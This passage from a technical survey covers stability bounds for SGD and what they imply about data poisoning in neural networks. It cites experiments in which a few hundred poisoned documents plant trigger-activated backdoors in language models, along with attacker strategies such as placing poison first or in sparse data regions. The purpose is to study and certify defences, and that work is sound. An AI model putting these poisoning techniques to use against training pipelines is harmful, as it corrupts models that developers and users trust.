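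Hardt and colleagues sketched a case in which full-batch gradient descent is unstable and SGD is stable. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) gave a proof in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*. Their model has one parameter, $w$, and predicts $w^2x^2 + wx$, with squared error as the loss. Half of the shared examples are $(x, y) = (-1, 1)$ and the other half are $(-1/2, 1)$. The average loss over these examples has two local minima, separated by a local maximum at $w \approx 0.598$.

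Near the hilltop, the remaining example's loss slopes slightly in opposite directions in the two datasets. If full-batch gradient descent starts close enough to the top, this slope determines which valley it enters. The final losses on some test point then differ by at least $1/2$, for every $n$ and every step size up to 1.

SGD behaves differently when it starts at the same hilltop. The two kinds of shared example have slopes there of about $-0.49$ and $0.49$, which cancel in the average but not in a single step. With a step size of 1, the first shared example sends both runs far down the same side. The runs can end up in different valleys only if the replaced example comes first, which has probability $1/n$. Charles and Papailiopoulos conclude that the expected change in loss for SGD is of order $1/n$.

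The contrast between full-batch descent and SGD depends on the starting point and the order of the examples. Full-batch descent goes wrong only from starting points in an interval whose width shrinks like $1/n$, because the replaced example has weight $1/n$ in the average. A random starting point would rarely fall inside that interval. SGD is stable here because both runs share the same random first step, so an attacker who controls the order could remove that protection by placing the poisoned example first.

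### Step sizes and curvature in real networks

For convex losses, the trainer can satisfy the condition $\alpha \le 2/\beta$ by computing $\beta$ and choosing a small enough step size. In neural networks, the curvature changes during training in a way that depends on the step size. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent tends to settle where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, known as the sharpness, is close to $2/\alpha$. They called this the edge of stability. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that the sharpness may rise or fall at first, depending on the initialization, but then reaches this value and hovers around it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that Cohen and colleagues documented the effect across architectures, datasets and loss functions.

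Reducing the step size therefore may not satisfy the condition for long. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the sharpness would settle near 20, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ near 200. The smoothness $\beta$ in the drift bounds is at least as large as the sharpness, because the Hessian of the training loss is the average of the per-example Hessians, and its largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue among them. At the edge of stability, $\alpha\beta$ is therefore at least about 2, and the worst-case factor $1 + \alpha\beta$ is at least about 3 per step.

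This factor is too pessimistic in the direction of greatest curvature, where the curvature is positive. In full-batch descent with the sharpness at the edge, $2/\alpha$, a small difference between two runs in that direction changes sign at each step without growing, as on a convex quadratic with $\alpha = 2/\beta$. *Edge Flow* (2026) describes the same oscillation in the displacement of a single run. But if the sharpness stays 5% above the edge, each step multiplies the difference by $-1.1$, and a hundred steps would make it almost 14,000 times larger.

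On a quadratic loss, this growth would continue without limit. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) explains that in neural networks, a self-stabilizing mechanism keeps the sharpness near $2/\alpha$. When the oscillation becomes large, changes in curvature across the loss surface push the run towards flatter regions. The oscillation then dies down and the sharpness starts rising again.

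An estimate of the gradient bound $L$ can also be too low if it is made early in training. *Rod Flow* (2026) divides training into three phases. Gradient norms first fall while the sharpness rises towards the edge of stability, then spike and fluctuate wildly when the run reaches it, and later vary smoothly. An estimate from the first phase would not include the later spikes. Per-example clipping avoids this problem, but it does not limit the curvature.

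The threshold $2/\alpha$ applies to plain full-batch gradient descent. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists corrections for momentum, batch size and preconditioning, which scales the gradient differently in different directions, as the Adam optimizer does. In *The Road Taken*, a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with several full-batch optimizers also showed systematic deviations from the usual thresholds.

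Sharpness measurements alone can't show whether the effect of poison grows exponentially in a real network. They give the largest positive curvature, but the doubling on the hilltop came from negative curvature. They also describe the loss around one run at a time, while drift depends on the gradients at two different points and can be measured directly with paired runs.

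## Testing whether deep networks are unstable or the bounds are loose

A vacuous stability bound for a neural network can mean that the proof is too weak or that one training example can change the model that much. A lower bound can distinguish these cases. To establish one, researchers find two datasets that differ in one example and show that training on them produces different models. If the lower bound is close to the upper bound, no proof can improve the upper bound much. For image classifiers trained with many passes over their data, the lower bound on uniform stability is close to 1, the largest possible value when the loss counts errors.

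### Networks that fit any label

Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one (the 0–1 loss), and a network trained on an image $x$ labelled "cat" predicts "cat" for it. If we change that one label to "dog", retrain, and the network now predicts "dog", the loss at the test point ($x$, "dog") falls from 1 to 0, so the uniform stability is 1. This argument doesn't depend on gradients, curvature or step sizes, so a sharper analysis of SGD can't lower that value.

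Suppose training fits the image's label only with probability $p$, whichever label it is. Then the first model is wrong about "dog" with probability at least $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the uniform stability is at least $2p - 1$.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how close $p$ comes to 1. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random class. The networks reached training accuracies between 99.3% and 100%, while their test accuracy stayed near 10%, the same as random guessing. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

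Each of these runs fits one random labelling, whereas the argument depends on two labellings that differ in a single label. The runs still bound the average change in loss. Changing one label in a randomly labelled dataset to another random class gives another randomly labelled dataset, so on average the network fits the new label as often as the old one. With $p = 0.952$, the average change in loss is at least 0.904. Uniform stability is a supremum, so it is also at least 0.904.

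Most of the labels in the data an attacker poisons are usually correct. To cover this case, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. So an attacker who knows exactly which image they want misclassified may need only one poisoned example, a copy of that image with the wrong label.

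The result also holds for cross-entropy loss, not just for counts of errors. Suppose the network fits whichever label it is trained on with a loss of 0.01, which means it gives that label a probability of 99%. The other label then has a probability of at most 1% and a loss of at least 4.6, so changing the training label changes the loss at the same test point by about 4.6.

The argument needs many passes, because the networks began to fit random labels only after seeing them several times. Regularization weakens the argument. With regularizers turned on, Inception still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels, which gives a lower limit of 0.8. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so the argument gives no lower limit there, but the failure doesn't prove that training was stable.

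Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that training over many passes is not uniformly stable. They were interested in generalization, where the problem is that uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels and so can't distinguish a network that learns from one that only memorizes. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents their experiment as central to the puzzle of why deep learning generalizes.

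### Memorization of ordinary data

Random labels are an extreme case, but networks also memorize in normal training. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how much a learner $A$ memorizes the label of example $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr\big[A(S) \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ at } x_i\big] - \Pr\big[A(S^{\setminus i}) \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ at } x_i\big]$$

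where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. This is the change in the expected 0–1 loss at $(x_i, y_i)$ when the trainer removes the example. Removal is the same as replacement by a zero-gradient dummy, so if such dummies are allowed, uniform stability is at least as large as the largest memorization value.

The average memorization value equals the generalization gap in expectation, so it is easy to estimate. In experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10 with its true labels had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 50.5%. The average memorization is therefore about 0.49, and at least one example must have a value at least that high. Their best Inception network had a gap of only 11 percentage points, so the same calculation gives a much weaker lower limit of 0.11, even though an Inception network can fit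 almost any label.

Feldman argues that accurate learners often have to memorize. Suppose each class consists of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species seen from different angles, and many of these are rare. Some subpopulations will then appear only once in a dataset. A learner that doesn't fit such an example may get the whole subpopulation wrong. It can't distinguish these examples in advance from outliers that will never recur, so to be accurate it has to fit both.

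He illustrates the loss of accuracy with 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Differentially private training, which limits memorization, shows a similar loss. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which private training lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

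On data like this, no training algorithm could have both a small uniform stability and the best accuracy, so the bounds fail partly because of the learning problem itself. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and language supported Feldman's model.

The strength of memorization varies across the data. If a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many correctly labelled members, the learner can infer the right label from the others and doesn't need to fit the wrong one. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a related pattern in a network that predicts properties of crystals. Its experiment removed one of 35,476 training records, retrained from the same seed, and repeated this for 200 different records. The loss after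 deletion tended to be higher when the record's label differed more from those of its neighbours. An attacker therefore does best in sparse regions of the data. Filtering is hard there because, as *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

Uniform stability can be 1 even if one bad label changes the model's prediction only at the poisoned input, which is where the memorization argument shows a change. *SoK* points out that some memorized examples have no significant effect on any test example. An attacker who wants to affect inputs they can't predict exactly usually needs to poison more than one example.

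### Lower limits from successful attacks

Any successful attack gives a lower limit on uniform stability. Suppose $k$ poisoned examples raise the expected loss at some test point $z$ by $D$. Insert them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_k$ from the clean one to the fully poisoned one. The single changes add up to the total:

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S_j); z) - \ell(A(S_{j-1}); z)\big] \le k\,\varepsilon_{\text{stab}}$$

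So at least one of the replacements raises the loss by $D/k$ or more, which means the uniform stability is at least $D/k$. This reverses the reasoning that extends a bound for one example to a bound for $k$. The reasoning works for any training algorithm, including ones that no stability theorem covers.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

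They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high for gibberish. With 250 documents, the average rise over three seeds exceeded 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

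The increase in perplexity from less than 50 to more than 200 must therefore happen between the 100th and the 250th document. By the chain argument, at least one document in that range raises the expected perplexity by 1 or more, for the 13-billion-parameter model as well as the smallest. The perplexity is measured on text that the model generated, whereas uniform stability compares losses on a fixed test example, so this is not strictly a limit on uniform stability.

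Their fine-tuning experiments do give such a limit. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer English questions in German when a trigger was present, using a single pass with a batch size of 1 on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack worked on more than 80% of triggered questions once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If the loss is 1 when the model switches to German and 0 otherwise, and the clean model never switches, then the uniform stability is at least $0.8/90$, or about 0.009, for all three sizes. A bound proportional to $1/n$ would fall a hundredfold over this range, so it would eventually contradict these results.

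Like these results, the convex bound for one pass at a constant step size, $2\alpha L k$, depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on $n$. Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their success rates. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo implies that a hundred times more clean data would raise the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%, though they warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

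Poisoning takes more examples when the step size is smaller, as the bound suggests. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning-rate multiplier for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. Under the convex bound, the number needed to reach a given drift would rise sixteenfold.

The agreement with the SGD bound is only in form, because the training loss of a language model is not convex and developers usually train these models with variants of Adam instead of plain SGD. Souly and colleagues don't name the optimizer for the models they trained from scratch, and OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works. This doesn't affect the chain argument, but it means that the comparison with the SGD bound does not test the theorem.

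Some results from Souly and colleagues also show that the non-convex bounds are too pessimistic. Those bounds allow every clean step to widen the gap between two runs, but in these experiments clean steps narrowed it, at least in the behavior the attacker targeted. Further fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor in a poisoned Llama model fade until it almost never worked. A language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model also weakened during further clean pretraining, although slowly.

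The table collects the lower limits on uniform stability. Each counts an error or an unwanted output as a loss of 1.

| Training | Evidence | Lower limit for one example |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks, many passes | Zhang, Bengio and colleagues: at least 99.3% of random labels fitted | 0.99 |
| Inception on ImageNet, many passes | Zhang, Bengio and colleagues: 95.2% of random labels fitted | 0.90 |
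| One hidden layer, true CIFAR-10 labels | Zhang, Bengio and colleagues: 49.5-point generalization gap | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning, one pass | Souly and colleagues: 80% success with at most 90 poisoned examples | 0.009 |

When SGD makes many passes over the data, the true stability constant is so close to 1 that any valid upper bound must be nearly vacuous. For one pass over a large dataset, the constant could be anywhere between 0.009 and 1, so a better analysis might still give a tighter bound.

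### How to do paired runs

Experiments can also measure drift directly. Hardt and colleagues removed one random example from a training set and called the rest $S$. They made $S'$ by replacing a random element of $S$ with the example they had removed. They trained the same model on both datasets from the same seed and recorded the distance between the two sets of weights in each layer after every 100 updates.

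They did this for four kinds of network, to see whether the result depended on the architecture:

| Data | Network | Notable settings |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network based on LeNet | Batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers | Constant step size, no regularization |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout |
| Penn Treebank, 929,000 words of text | Two-layer recurrent network (LSTM) | Batches of 20, no dropout |

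The drift grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It also tended to rise and fall with the generalization gap, and halving the step size roughly halved that gap. The extra harm from early replacements was clearest for AlexNet. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their bounds were pessimistic.

That conclusion holds for these replacements over all of training, but the measurements can't rule out a short burst of exponential growth. A separation of $10^{-8}$ that doubles at every step, as on the hilltop loss, exceeds 0.2 after 25 steps. If the separation then levels off, measurements 100 updates apart would show only the slow growth that follows. To look for such a burst, an experimenter should record the separation at every step for the first few hundred steps after the replaced example appears.

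Both runs must also share everything except the replaced example, including the initial weights, data order, random image crops and dropout masks. Sharing the seed is not enough, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny resulting rounding differences can grow.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the pretraining of a billion-parameter language model with the same seed, code and data. They gave all the models the same safety training, then measured how often each one complied with 3,212 prompts designed to get around it. The compliance rates had an average correlation of 0.844 between models from different runs with the same seed, barely higher than the 0.814 for different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models built on the same pretraining run.

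In such a setup, two runs that differ in one document would drift far apart even if the document had no effect. The simplest check is to run a control pair on identical data. With deterministic software, the drift between the two control runs should be exactly zero. If it isn't, the experimenter has to compare the drift from replacing a document with the drift between control pairs.

### Tiny changes to the weights

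Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all such noise and studied the smallest changes that make two runs diverge. They trained a network to some step, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same batches with deterministic computations. In some experiments they changed the weights along the gradient of a random batch, which resembles what happens when one run takes a step on a different example.

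To test whether the final networks were really different, the researchers measured how far the loss rose above its endpoint values along the straight line between the two parameter vectors. They call this rise a barrier. There is no barrier between nearby solutions in the same valley of the loss.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization by less than typical hardware rounding noise produced a barrier. Changes that small had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

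This fits Hardt and colleagues' finding that early replacements do more harm, and it suggests that the burn-in argument gives little protection in practice. The run had 25,000 steps, so its first 0.5% is 125 steps. With batches of 128, one pass over CIFAR-10 takes about 390 steps, so any given example has about a one-in-three chance of appearing during the most sensitive period.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the runs did not grow exponentially over training. But the distance followed almost the same curve for initial changes of very different sizes, so it did not stay proportional to the initial change. Rapid early growth up to a common ceiling would explain both findings, although Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

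Only some of the remedies from convex theory helped. Using larger batches and increasing the step size more slowly at the start of training made the runs diverge less. Weight decay made them diverge more, although it draws runs together on a convex loss. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, but for some language tasks longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable.

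In language models, the sensitive period can come after the start of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At step 2,000 they changed the weights by a relative amount of about $10^{-5}$, then continued the changed and unchanged runs on the same batches. After 200 more steps, the two models' most likely next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases. Only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical, yet their validation losses were almost equal.

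The same change at step 4,000 had little effect. After 1,000 further steps, the models that split at step 2,000 disagreed on about 27% of tokens, while those that split at step 4,000 disagreed on at most 1.5%. Across ten checkpoints, the step size at the time of the change correlated with the later separation at 0.984. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further from an existing checkpoint, average disagreement was only 2.3%.

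Liu, Xie and colleagues also changed the running averages of past gradients that AdamW stores, but not the weights. The runs separated about as far as before. Comparisons of paired runs with such an optimizer should therefore include its stored averages as well as the weights, because a poisoned example can change those averages and so affect later steps.

### Divergence without control

Large drift between paired runs, which share a seed but differ in one training example, is weak evidence that an attacker can control the result of training if almost any change to the data causes similar drift. Replacing one harmless photograph with another may separate the runs as much as a poisoned example would. Uniform stability, unlike drift, compares losses averaged over seeds. If a replacement changes which model each seed produces but not the distribution of models across seeds, those averages stay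 the same even though the paired runs drift apart.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates this by retraining models with different single examples removed. For a fixed test input, the outputs varied widely from seed to seed, but their distributions were very similar whichever example was missing. The averages did differ, but this was visible only with many seeds. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes roughly 800 independent runs on each dataset.

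This protection depends on a secret seed. Suppose 1% of training runs misclassify the attacker's target, and even a tiny change to one example works like drawing a new seed. An attacker who knew the seed and could reproduce the training exactly would then need to try about 100 variants of a harmless-looking example, on average, to find one that causes the error. A bound on the average over seeds would not rule out this attack, though it is more realistic for small models because each trial requires a full training run.

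### Why random replacements underestimate an attacker

Hardt and colleagues replaced one ordinary example with another. An attacker can choose a much worse replacement, so the drift in such an experiment is only a lower limit on the worst case. In logistic regression, for example, a model late in training may give the wrong label a probability of 5% on a typical clean example of norm 1. With a step size of 0.1, replacing one such example with another separates the runs by at most $0.1 \times (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.01$ at that step. The same kind of example with the wrong label has a gradient of length 0.95 and can separate them by 0.1, ten times as much.

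More random trials are an inefficient way to close this gap. If one replacement in 10,000 is dangerous, 200 random trials have a 98% chance of missing it. It is better to test mislabelled examples, known backdoor attacks and examples optimized to cause the largest change, to place them where training is most sensitive, and to report the largest effect along with the average.

The choice of test inputs matters just as much. When Souly and colleagues inserted a backdoor into Pythia, the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and only prompts with the trigger revealed the attack. Paired runs can prove that a procedure is unstable, but they can't prove that it is safe, because even a careful search can miss the worst case.

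### Why parameters can drift while predictions stay the same

A network's parameters can drift a long way without changing its predictions. In a network with a hidden layer, exchanging two hidden units together with all their connections can move the parameter vector a long way, but every output stays the same. A drift bound includes this movement, so multiplying it by $L$ can give a large bound on the change in loss even though the loss has not changed.

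Kwok and colleagues tested whether such exchanges explained the divergence in their experiments by reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers remained. The networks also represented the same images differently, so the divergence probably reflected real differences in what they had learned. In fine-tuned language models, however, parameter distance and barriers showed little or no correlation.

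The distance between two runs' parameters can even shrink while their predictions move further apart. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained their larger model with a combination of the optimizers AdamW and Muon. As training continued, the relative distance between the two runs' parameters fell from 0.00022 to 0.00004, while the difference between their predicted probabilities grew by about half.

The average loss can hide changes in individual predictions as well. In the small model, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56% because as many answers became right as became wrong. Liu, Xie and colleagues explain that most tokens that changed were close calls, where a small shift in probability can change the model's first choice. A paired experiment should therefore record individual predictions and their margins,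 along with drift and average loss.

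## Replacing worst-case constants without losing the guarantee

The constants $L$ and $\beta$ have to hold for every example and every parameter vector, and real training runs rarely come close to them. Researchers have found smaller values by averaging over the data, using special properties of certain networks, adding noise to the updates, and analysing the one dataset that a trainer has. These methods can all help predict performance on new data, but a bound covers poisoning only if it still holds when the attacker picks the worst possible replacement example.

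### Averaging over clean data

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replace most of the worst case with an average. They define on-average stability as

$$\sup_i \; \mathbb{E}_{S,z}\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random clean dataset, $z$ is one more draw from the same distribution, and $S^{(i)}$ is $S$ with its $i$-th example replaced by $z$. Only the position $i$ is still a worst case.

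For one shuffled pass on a smooth convex loss with step sizes $\alpha_t = c/\sqrt{t}$, they prove a bound of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,r}\;T^{1/4} + c\,\sigma\sqrt{T}}{n}$$

As in the on-average bound of Wang and colleagues, $r$ is the excess expected loss at the starting point and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients. The worst-case bound of Hardt and colleagues is of order $\sqrt{T}/n$ wherever training starts. The new bound can be close to zero if the starting point is good and the gradients vary little.

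An attacker can do harm even when on-average stability is zero. Suppose a pretrained linear classifier already gives every clean input a margin of at least 2, and the trainer continues with the rounded hinge loss. All clean gradients are zero, so the parameters never move, and replacing one clean example with another changes nothing. But a mislabelled input of norm 1 has a gradient of norm 1, and one step on it moves the parameters by $\alpha = 0.1$.

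An average limits the harm from replacements that are common in clean data. If random replacements cause an average drift of 0.004, then a type of example that makes up 1% of the data can cause an average drift of at most 0.4. For a type that makes up one in a million examples, the limit is 4,000. An attacker can also submit a type of example that never occurs in clean data, and the average puts no limit on the drift it causes.

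Kuzborskij and Lampert also have a bound for non-convex losses that lie between 0 and 1, with step sizes $c/t$:

$$\frac{1 + 1/(c\gamma_1)}{n}\,\big(2cL^2\big)^{1/(1+c\gamma_1)}\,\big(\bar{R}\,T\big)^{c\gamma_1/(1+c\gamma_1)}$$

This resembles the burn-in theorem, with $\beta$ replaced by a number $\gamma_1$ that depends mainly on the average curvature at the starting point. The bound also depends on the expected loss of the final model, $\bar{R}$, which lowers it further. But the theorem requires $c \le 1/(4(2\beta \ln T)^2)$, so the worst-case $\beta$ still restricts the step size. With $\beta = 50$ and one pass over 50,000 examples, $c$ can be at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If $L = 1$, the parameters move by less than 0.000003 over the whole pass.

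Kuzborskij and Lampert trained a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST and found that their bound was about ten times smaller than that of Hardt and colleagues. They estimated the constants from the largest values they saw during training, which gave $L \approx 79$ and $\beta \approx 1{,}692$. With this $\beta$, their theorem requires $c$ below $10^{-9}$ even for a run of 1,000 steps, but they used $c = 0.001$, so the theorem does not support the value they plotted. Estimates from a clean run are also weak evidence about the gradient of an example that an attacker has yet to submit.

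Zhang and colleagues give a smaller on-average bound for the same setting, of order $T^{c\gamma_1}/n^{1+c\gamma_1}$. The proof follows the one for their worst-case bound, so it appears to repeat the mistake of double-counting the chance of using the replaced example. A corrected bound would still average over clean replacements.

Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using their bounds to choose among starting points, for instance by picking the pretrained model with the lowest loss on the training data. Poisoned data can change that choice, so the trainer has to use trusted data to make it, as with any other tuning.

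Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe an intermediate notion, data-dependent uniform stability, which averages over clean datasets but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test point:

$$\sup_{i,\,z',\,z} \; \mathbb{E}_S\,\big|\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z)\big|$$

The supremum is outside the average, so this attacker has to choose the replacement $z'$ before seeing the dataset. The definition therefore does not cover an attacker who picks $z'$ to suit the actual examples. It also covers only one replacement. A dataset that already contains a poisoned example is not a random clean dataset, so adding up the bounds for $k$ single changes does not give a bound for $k$ poisoned examples.

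### Wide networks

The worst case for a non-convex loss assumes strong negative curvature, which pushes two runs apart on clean examples, but some very wide networks have almost none. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units and fixed output weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, trained with full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The most negative curvature the analysis must allow for shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so in a wide enough network each step is almost non-expansive, and the step size can stay constant.

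Their theorem bounds the generalization gap, and its replacement example is an independent copy from the clean distribution. The proof needs this random draw only near the end, where it uses the training loss to limit the average gradient of the replaced example. The curvature argument holds for any inputs and labels within fixed limits. If we use a gradient bound $L$ at that point instead, the same recursion gives

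$$\text{drift} \le C\,\frac{2\alpha L T k}{n}$$

for $k$ poisoned examples and a moderate constant $C$. This is the convex bound for full-batch training, up to that constant. It gives up the main advantage of the original result, which is that the generalization bound shrinks when the clean data are easy to fit.

The required width grows roughly with the cube of $\alpha T$. For a sigmoid network with inputs of norm at most 1 and a loss of at most 1, Richards and Kuzborskij's condition requires about 2,800 hidden units for 100 steps of size 0.1, and 1.7 million for 1,000 steps. The activation function must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU, $\max(0, s)$.

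*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* covers ReLU. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies the output by $a^H$, so the predicted label depends only on the direction of the weight vector. An update with step size $\alpha_t$ changes this direction as if the step size were $\alpha_t\|w_t\|^{H-2}$. For $H = 3$, the weights shrink during training with the paper's loss, so the step size can decay like $1/\sqrt{t}$ while the direction moves in steps that decay like $1/t$, as the burn-in argument requires. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 learned faster and reached better accuracy with the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule than with $1/t$.

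The obstacle to using this result against poisoning is that it assumes the training loss, measured with the weights scaled to length 1, never falls below half the lowest expected loss that any weights can achieve on the noisy labels. A network that memorizes its labels violates this assumption. The paper shows that the assumption is close to necessary, because a lower training loss would create a large generalization gap.

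Two other results for wide networks are less useful to a defender. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends guarantees for kernel methods to deep networks trained by SGD, if the width grows polynomially with $n$. It bounds the expected loss on clean data but does not limit the effect of an arbitrary replacement. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses the full worst-case definition, with a supremum over all neighbouring datasets and test points, but it analyses stochastic Gauss-Newton, which uses curvature information to rescale each update, rather than SGD.

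### Adding noise to every update

Noise in the updates can make a training run gradually forget an earlier difference, even when the loss is not convex. Zhu and colleagues prove this for losses that satisfy

$$\langle \nabla \ell(u; z) - \nabla \ell(v; z),\, u - v \rangle \ge a\|u - v\|^2 - b$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$. The condition allows hills and valleys in a limited region but makes distant parameter vectors move towards each other. The replacement can be any example whose norm is below a fixed limit, so an attacker who respects that limit is covered. For a given batch size, the bound is of order $1/n$ and stops growing with the number of steps.

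The bound may take extremely long to stop growing, though. For Gaussian noise, the paper gives an explicit estimate of how quickly earlier differences between the runs fade. If the step size is 0.1 and the relevant region around the minimum has radius 1, the estimated rate is below $e^{-100}$ per step, and the bound keeps growing for about $10^{43}$ steps. The true rate may be much faster, but a trainer can't rely on that.

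The guarantee also compares the distributions of the final parameters, so the noise has to stay secret, like the seed of an ordinary run.

Without noise, Zhu and colleagues still obtain a bound that does not grow with time, but for large $n$ it approaches a distance of $\sqrt{2b/a}$ instead of zero. If we know only that the data loss has gradient bound $L$ and that the trainer uses weight decay $\lambda$, the best choice of $a$ and $b$ gives a limit of $2.8L/\lambda$. The bound is then vacuous for two runs that start at zero, because weight decay keeps each run within $L/\lambda$ of zero, so they can never be more than $2L/\lambda$ apart.

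### Fixing the dataset but keeping the worst replacement

A trainer who wants to protect one model does not need a bound for every possible dataset. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore define dataset-specific stability, which fixes the observed data $S$:

$$\bar{\varepsilon}(S) = \sup_{i,\,z',\,z} \big|\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z)\big|$$

The replacement $z'$ can still be any example, so this definition passes the test. The initial parameters and the order of the data are also fixed, which means the attacker may know them.

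They bound this quantity for a neural network using Abstract Gradient Training, a method by Sosnin and colleagues. The method starts with a box that contains only the initial parameters. At every training step, it bounds each coordinate of the update over all parameters in the current box and all ways of replacing $k$ examples, then moves the sides of the box so that the box contains every possible result.

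The final box contains every parameter vector that training could produce after at most $k$ replacements. To certify a prediction, the defender passes the test input through the network with intervals in place of weights. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, $k$ or fewer replacements cannot change the label. The guarantee also holds if the observed dataset already contains up to $k$ poisoned examples, because the clean dataset is then within $k$ replacements of it.

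The method needs no convexity and no value for $\beta$, and it also works for momentum and Adam. Arbitrary replacements do require gradient clipping.

### Why the box can be too large

The box usually contains many parameter vectors that no attack can reach, partly because the method picks the $k$ worst examples separately for each parameter. Sosnin and colleagues note that the examples that raise one weight the most are unlikely to be the ones that raise another the most.

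The box also never gets narrower, even when clean steps bring the runs closer together. On the quadratic loss $w^2/8$, a step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance between two runs by 0.975. The interval calculation treats the starting position and the gradient as varying independently, so it multiplies the width of the box by 1.025. After 100 steps, the true distance has fallen to 8% of its original value, while the box is almost 12 times as wide. For linear models, the formulas for convex losses avoid this problem.

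Mini-batches loosen the bound further because the algorithm allows for $k$ replaced examples in each batch without tracking how many the attacker has already used. In a pass of 500 batches, it allows for up to $500k$ uses of poisoned examples, when the true number is $k$. Full-batch training avoids this overcounting.

More expensive versions of the method can compute the reachable parameters exactly, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker cite such constructions for particular linear models.

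### Tests on small networks and classification heads

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested their approach on four kinds of data. One, half-moons, is an artificial task with two interlocking crescents of points. In the ImageNet and hate-speech tasks, they trained only a small network, called a head, on features from a larger model with fixed weights. The larger model was ResNet-18 for images and Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B for text.

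| Task | Training examples | Trained network | Steps | Clipping value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
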